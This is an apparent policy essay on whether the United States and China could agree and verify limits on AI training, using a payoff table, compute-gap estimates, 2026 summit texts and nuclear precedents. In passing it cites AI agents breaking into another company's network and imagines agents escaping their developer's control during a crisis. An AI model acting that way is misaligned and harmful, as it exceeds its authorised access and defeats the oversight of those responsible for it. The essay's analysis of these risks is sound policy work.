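As a crude fallback, inspectors who cannot establish what a cluster is doing can demand that its owner switch it off. They can verify fairly easily that a data centre is idle. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this enough to control any site that inspectors know about, though they leave aside the law, the cost and the politics. Shutting down the example cluster would leave its owner with $3 billion of idle chips.

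The remaining disagreement is largely about time. Amodo points to the American research programme that developed ways to detect nuclear tests, and to the 1988 experiment in which American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. Daley cites the international group of seismic experts whose methods later went into the test-ban treaty's monitoring system, but notes that they worked for two decades, probably far longer than is available for AI. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, describes a new field that is short of people and money. More of both would help, and export controls already give the United States a reason to test location checks on real chips. China might distrust tools first developed to enforce those controls, which is a reason to include Chinese engineers in the trials from the start. The trials could begin before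 either government accepted a limit on AI.

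## Whether the United States and China would accept limits in time

Inspections can help only if both governments want a limit. Daley, whose plan for declared training runs assumes that they do, writes that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". Disagreements about an AI treaty are often about whether Washington and Beijing have that interest. Restraint appeals to both governments if each fears an accident or a surprise more than it values the lead, but it fails if either expects a lead to last and decide the contest.

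### When a lead is worth the risk

Suppose each government can either restrain its companies or let them race. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with the American one first. Joint restraint is always set to zero for both countries.

| Choices | Rivalry alone | Loss of control would harm both | Same danger, but a lead would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only the US races | 6, −6 | −2, −14 | 12, −28 |
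| Only China races | −6, 6 | −14, −2 | −28, 12 |
| Both race | −2, −2 | −10, −10 | 2, −22 |

Under rivalry alone, a country that gets a lead gains 6 and the other loses 6. If both race, neither gets ahead and each wastes 2. Whatever the other does, each government does better by racing, so both end up at −2, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither raced. In this prisoner's dilemma, a treaty would help both countries, but each could gain by cheating, so it would need inspections and penalties.

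Now suppose any race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a loss of control that lowers each country's payoff by 80, including the leader's. That takes 8 off every expected payoff except the one for joint restraint. Racing alone is now worth −2, less than joint restraint, so a government that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too. If it thinks the rival is racing, it will still race, because racing gives it −10 and holding back gives it −14. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither government gains by cheating on joint restraint, so inspections are most useful here for reassuring each that the other is holding back.

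In the last column the danger is the same, but a lead is worth 20 because it lasts, and the United States has a four-in-five chance of winning if both countries race. The United States does better by racing, whatever China does. It also does better when both race than when both hold back, so it would not sign even if inspections were perfect.

With these numbers, the United States would come to prefer joint restraint to an open race once the chance of disaster passed 12.5 per cent, and it would stop gaining from racing alone at 25 per cent. Good verification matters most between those two figures, where the United States would want a treaty but also be tempted to break it.

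Nobody knows how much each country would gain or lose by accepting limits, and the two governments may judge the danger very differently. American officials talk as though their country's lead is worth a great deal. In June 2026 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In November he said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's leaders talk more about keeping AI under human control, but this is weaker evidence of fear than it seems, because a country that is behind gains from almost anything that slows the country ahead.

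### How large the American lead is

The American lead is clearest in computing power. The Chinese technology company Huawei runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, estimates that the centre's chips have the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) puts that at about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

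This gap gives Washington a reason to think it would win a race, but China can still train large models. If each H100 equivalent sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, Horinger could finish a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in six weeks, and Colossus 2 could finish it in three days. The largest runs today are several times bigger and would take Horinger months, but it could still complete them. A country that can train such models can also lose control of one, so a large American lead would not protect Americans from a Chinese accident.

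The gap also affects how much each side would give up by accepting a limit. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations. Horinger would take nearly a year to reach that figure and Colossus 2 about 25 days. Unless China joined several sites together, it would give up little for now, while the United States would give up something it can already do. China therefore has more reason than the United States to accept such a cap.

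Chip supply also favors the United States and probably will for some years. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, at 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives an overall gap of about 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly estimates that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output.

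The Council on Foreign Relations uses that estimate to argue for keeping export controls, and says that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The lead depends partly on what Washington lets companies sell. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind. Chinese commentators say that more curbs will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). There is some evidence for this. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that Huawei's newest chips already handle much of the live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models, although running a model demands less of the hardware than training one.

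The gap in model quality is much smaller. The best Chinese models are only months behind the best publicly available American ones, though the leading American companies also have stronger unreleased models. Chinese developers have probably kept up by using chips they bought earlier or rented abroad, and by learning from published research. If a hundredfold or greater advantage in chip production yields a lead of months, the lead looks temporary, which favours restraint.

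But a lead of a few months may soon matter more. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) finds that the length of the tasks AI can complete, most of them in software, is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model half a year ahead can handle tasks about three times as long. If AI takes over AI research, the country with more chips can run many more artificial researchers, so its lead might grow instead of shrinking.

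The hardest problem for Bengio's case is that expecting AI to improve itself soon gives people a strong reason to want a treaty quickly, but may also lead a government to conclude that the lead is about to become decisive. Daley says restraint is unattractive to the leading country in that situation. The counter-argument, given in the table, is that a decisive lead is worth having only if the leading country can control what it has built.

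### What the two governments have put in writing

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Before the first meeting, China suggested a formal AI dialogue led by Bessent and the Chinese vice finance minister, Liao Min, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. The article notes that neither man's agency specialises in AI.

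In September, after Xi's state visit, the United States and China committed in writing to hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", meeting next in November, and to set up a communication channel for incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese State Council's statement describe these commitments in nearly identical sentences, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the same two points. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

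Neither text limits any model or training run. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The Center on International Cooperation fairly calls the deal narrow.

The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text says AI throughout. The discrepancy is small, but it is a reason to read later announcements carefully, because one government's description of what both have agreed may differ from what the other is willing to write down.

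Accounts of the November talks rely much more heavily on such descriptions. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). A ban on building superintelligence would need a definition of it, but the leaders discussed it without going into one, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

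China's account is more limited. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and make sure it "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view, and the only agreement it reports is to draw up an action plan for relations in general. Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

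The claim about military decisions comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that both presidents wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", a much smaller category. A drone that picks its own target might break the broader rule without breaking the narrower one. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work.

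The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments recorded it. It remains the firmer of the two commitments, though neither limits which AI models companies may train.

The two countries continued to compete throughout. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent.

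### The hotline of 1963

Commentators have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was actually a teleprinter link. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev broadcast one of his on the radio to save time. The two governments signed a memorandum on the link in June 1963, and it was working ten weeks later.

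The memorandum was more concrete than the AI texts. Its annex set out the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a backup radio circuit through Tangier, and the equipment each side would supply. But it was just as vague about when to use the link, stating only that it was for emergencies. The United States and the Soviet Union were more exact in 1971, when they agreed which nuclear accidents they would report to each other. Vagueness is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the AI channel, provided that somebody fills in the details in less than the eight years it took then.

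During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* by mistake, and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were on their way to help the ship. A similar channel for AI could help if an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's. Washington could explain that it had not ordered the attack, which would be better than saying nothing even if Beijing did not believe it.

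The hotline could not limit weapons, and the world's nuclear arsenal kept growing for another 23 years. The partial test ban followed within weeks of the memorandum, but it came from a separate negotiation that had started in 1958. By this comparison, the September agreement lowers the risk that an AI accident starts a conflict, but it is little indication of whether either country will accept a cap.

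### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The United States first offered to accept limits on nuclear weapons while it was the only country that had them. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented Washington at the UN, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with mining. The authority would be able to punish violations, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

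Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban the weapons and destroy existing ones, and then work out controls. The Soviet Union also wanted to keep its veto. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was useless without Soviet consent.

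Each government had asked the other to take its risk first. Baruch's terms would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own programme while the United States still had the bomb. Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm with no way to check on its rival. The Soviet Union was also already working on a bomb and expected to catch up. A country that is behind may refuse to freeze a gap it thinks it can close, and the payoff table leaves out this obstacle.

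American officials also misjudged how long their nuclear lead would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years to build an atomic bomb, but it took four. Although this is only one case, it should make American officials wary of confident estimates that China is many years behind in AI.

Negotiators could easily have the same argument over AI about which step comes first. The United States might want inspectors in Chinese data centres before it slowed its own companies, and China might want export controls lifted before it let inspectors in. The two countries could avoid this by taking small steps at the same time. MIRI's proposal that each country begin by counting its own chips is a good example.

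### From the Irish resolution to a treaty in force

Negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty lasted much longer than those on the Baruch Plan, which failed. Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, raised the idea of a non-proliferation treaty at the UN in 1958. In December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution that called for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

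The United States and the Soviet Union then argued for years over a proposed NATO nuclear force, which the Soviet Union feared would give West Germany a share in controlling American weapons. They presented rival draft treaties in 1965. After the United States dropped the proposal, they presented identical drafts in August 1967, leaving the article on inspections blank until the following January. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968. It entered into force in March 1970, eight years and three months after the Irish resolution, and China tested its first bomb during that time.

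Other agreements were faster. The last column of the table shows when an AI agreement would take effect if negotiators started in January 2027 and worked at the same speed.

| Precedent | Counted from | Time taken | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of short-range weapons, 1991 | Bush's announcement | 8 days to Gorbachev's reply | January 2027 |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Kennedy's announcement of talks in Moscow | 4 months | May 2027 |
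| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | First American and Soviet drafts | 16 months | May 2028 |
| Missile limits, 1972 | Opening of talks | 2 years 11 months | December 2029 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | Irish resolution | 8 years 3 months | April 2035 |

The test ban took longer to negotiate than it appears, since diplomats had already been discussing one for nearly five years. More importantly, none of the four faster agreements involved inspectors on American or Soviet territory. The two powers relied on satellites, sensors and aircraft, or did without verification. An AI limit that needed people or equipment inside data centres would probably take longer to negotiate, unless engineers had tested the verification methods beforehand.

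### How much time there may be

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all its participating forecasters say that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development substantially. Previously, the forecaster who expected it soonest gave even odds of its arriving before 2029. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Another forecasting group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

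Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) estimated when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens this century. The median estimate was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

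The forecasts differ partly because replacing AI researchers is a narrower task than outperforming lawyers, teachers and everyone else who works at a desk. The institute also polled its panel in April and May, before much of the evidence behind the shorter forecasts was available. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

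But other evidence suggests that AI can speed up researchers' work more easily than it can replace them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The better model achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments.

For AI research itself, dates in the next few years seem more plausible than the panel's. But these forecasts can move by a year or more in one update, so they are a poor basis for naming a particular year, though they can rule out some plans. Even a negotiation as slow as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's would finish in time if the panel is right. If the AI Futures Project is right, only a negotiation as quick as the two fastest precedents would, and a treaty on the scale of MIRI's draft almost certainly would not.

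After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) called the prospects for Chinese–American cooperation on AI promising over the long term. If the shorter forecasts are right, that cooperation may come too late.

Companies acting alone cannot create much extra time. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A joint pause by the United States and China would presumably do far more, because no competitor could overtake them in the meantime.

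The 1991 withdrawals are perhaps the best model for a very short deadline. Each president announced what his own country would do, invited the other to match it, and could have changed course if the other refused. Trump and Xi could do the same with a temporary limit on the largest training runs. Neither could be sure the other was complying, but satellites and intelligence agencies could watch the biggest sites, and either government could resume training within days. This assumes both presidents want to slow down, but in September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

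### Whether it takes a crisis

Many people doubt that either government will accept real limits until something frightens it badly, as the Cuban missile crisis frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev. History gives this view some support, since the hotline and the test ban both came within ten months of that crisis, after years of test-ban talks had produced no treaty.

Fear has already had some effect on AI policy. Before the May summit, White House officials acknowledged that systems like Anthropic's Mythos had made a communication channel with China essential, according to Republic World. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, Trump had dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media had called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States. Within weeks of those exchanges, the two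 governments agreed on the dialogue and the channel. They did so without a deadly disaster first, but the agreement doesn't require either side to give anything up.

But governments have also made nuclear agreements without a crisis. In 1959, three years before the Cuban missile crisis, twelve countries including the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions on the continent and lets members inspect one another's stations. The Irish resolution also passed before the crisis, in 1961. And a crisis does not reliably lead to restraint. Soviet leaders backed down over Cuba from a position of weakness, and they spent the following years building missiles so that they would not have to do so again. A government that lost an AI confrontation might likewise decide it needed more chips.

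An AI crisis could also be harder to end than the Cuban missile crisis, when Khrushchev was able to order his missiles home. If AI agents have escaped their developer's control, neither president may be able to call them off, and each may suspect that the other sent them. Kennedy later put the odds of war over Cuba at between one in three and even. If governments wait for a similar crisis before agreeing to limits, they accept similar odds, with no assurance that people would still be in control afterwards.

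A crisis can make leaders sign quickly, but they usually sign something that officials have already prepared. American negotiators had proposed rapid communications between heads of government in April 1962, six months before the Cuban missile crisis, and the test-ban diplomats had years of drafts to work from. Similar preparation for AI would mean agreeing now on what counts as an incident, testing inspection equipment with Chinese and American engineers, and drafting a short text on the largest training runs. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and they could agree on the definition of an incident there without either country giving up any chips.
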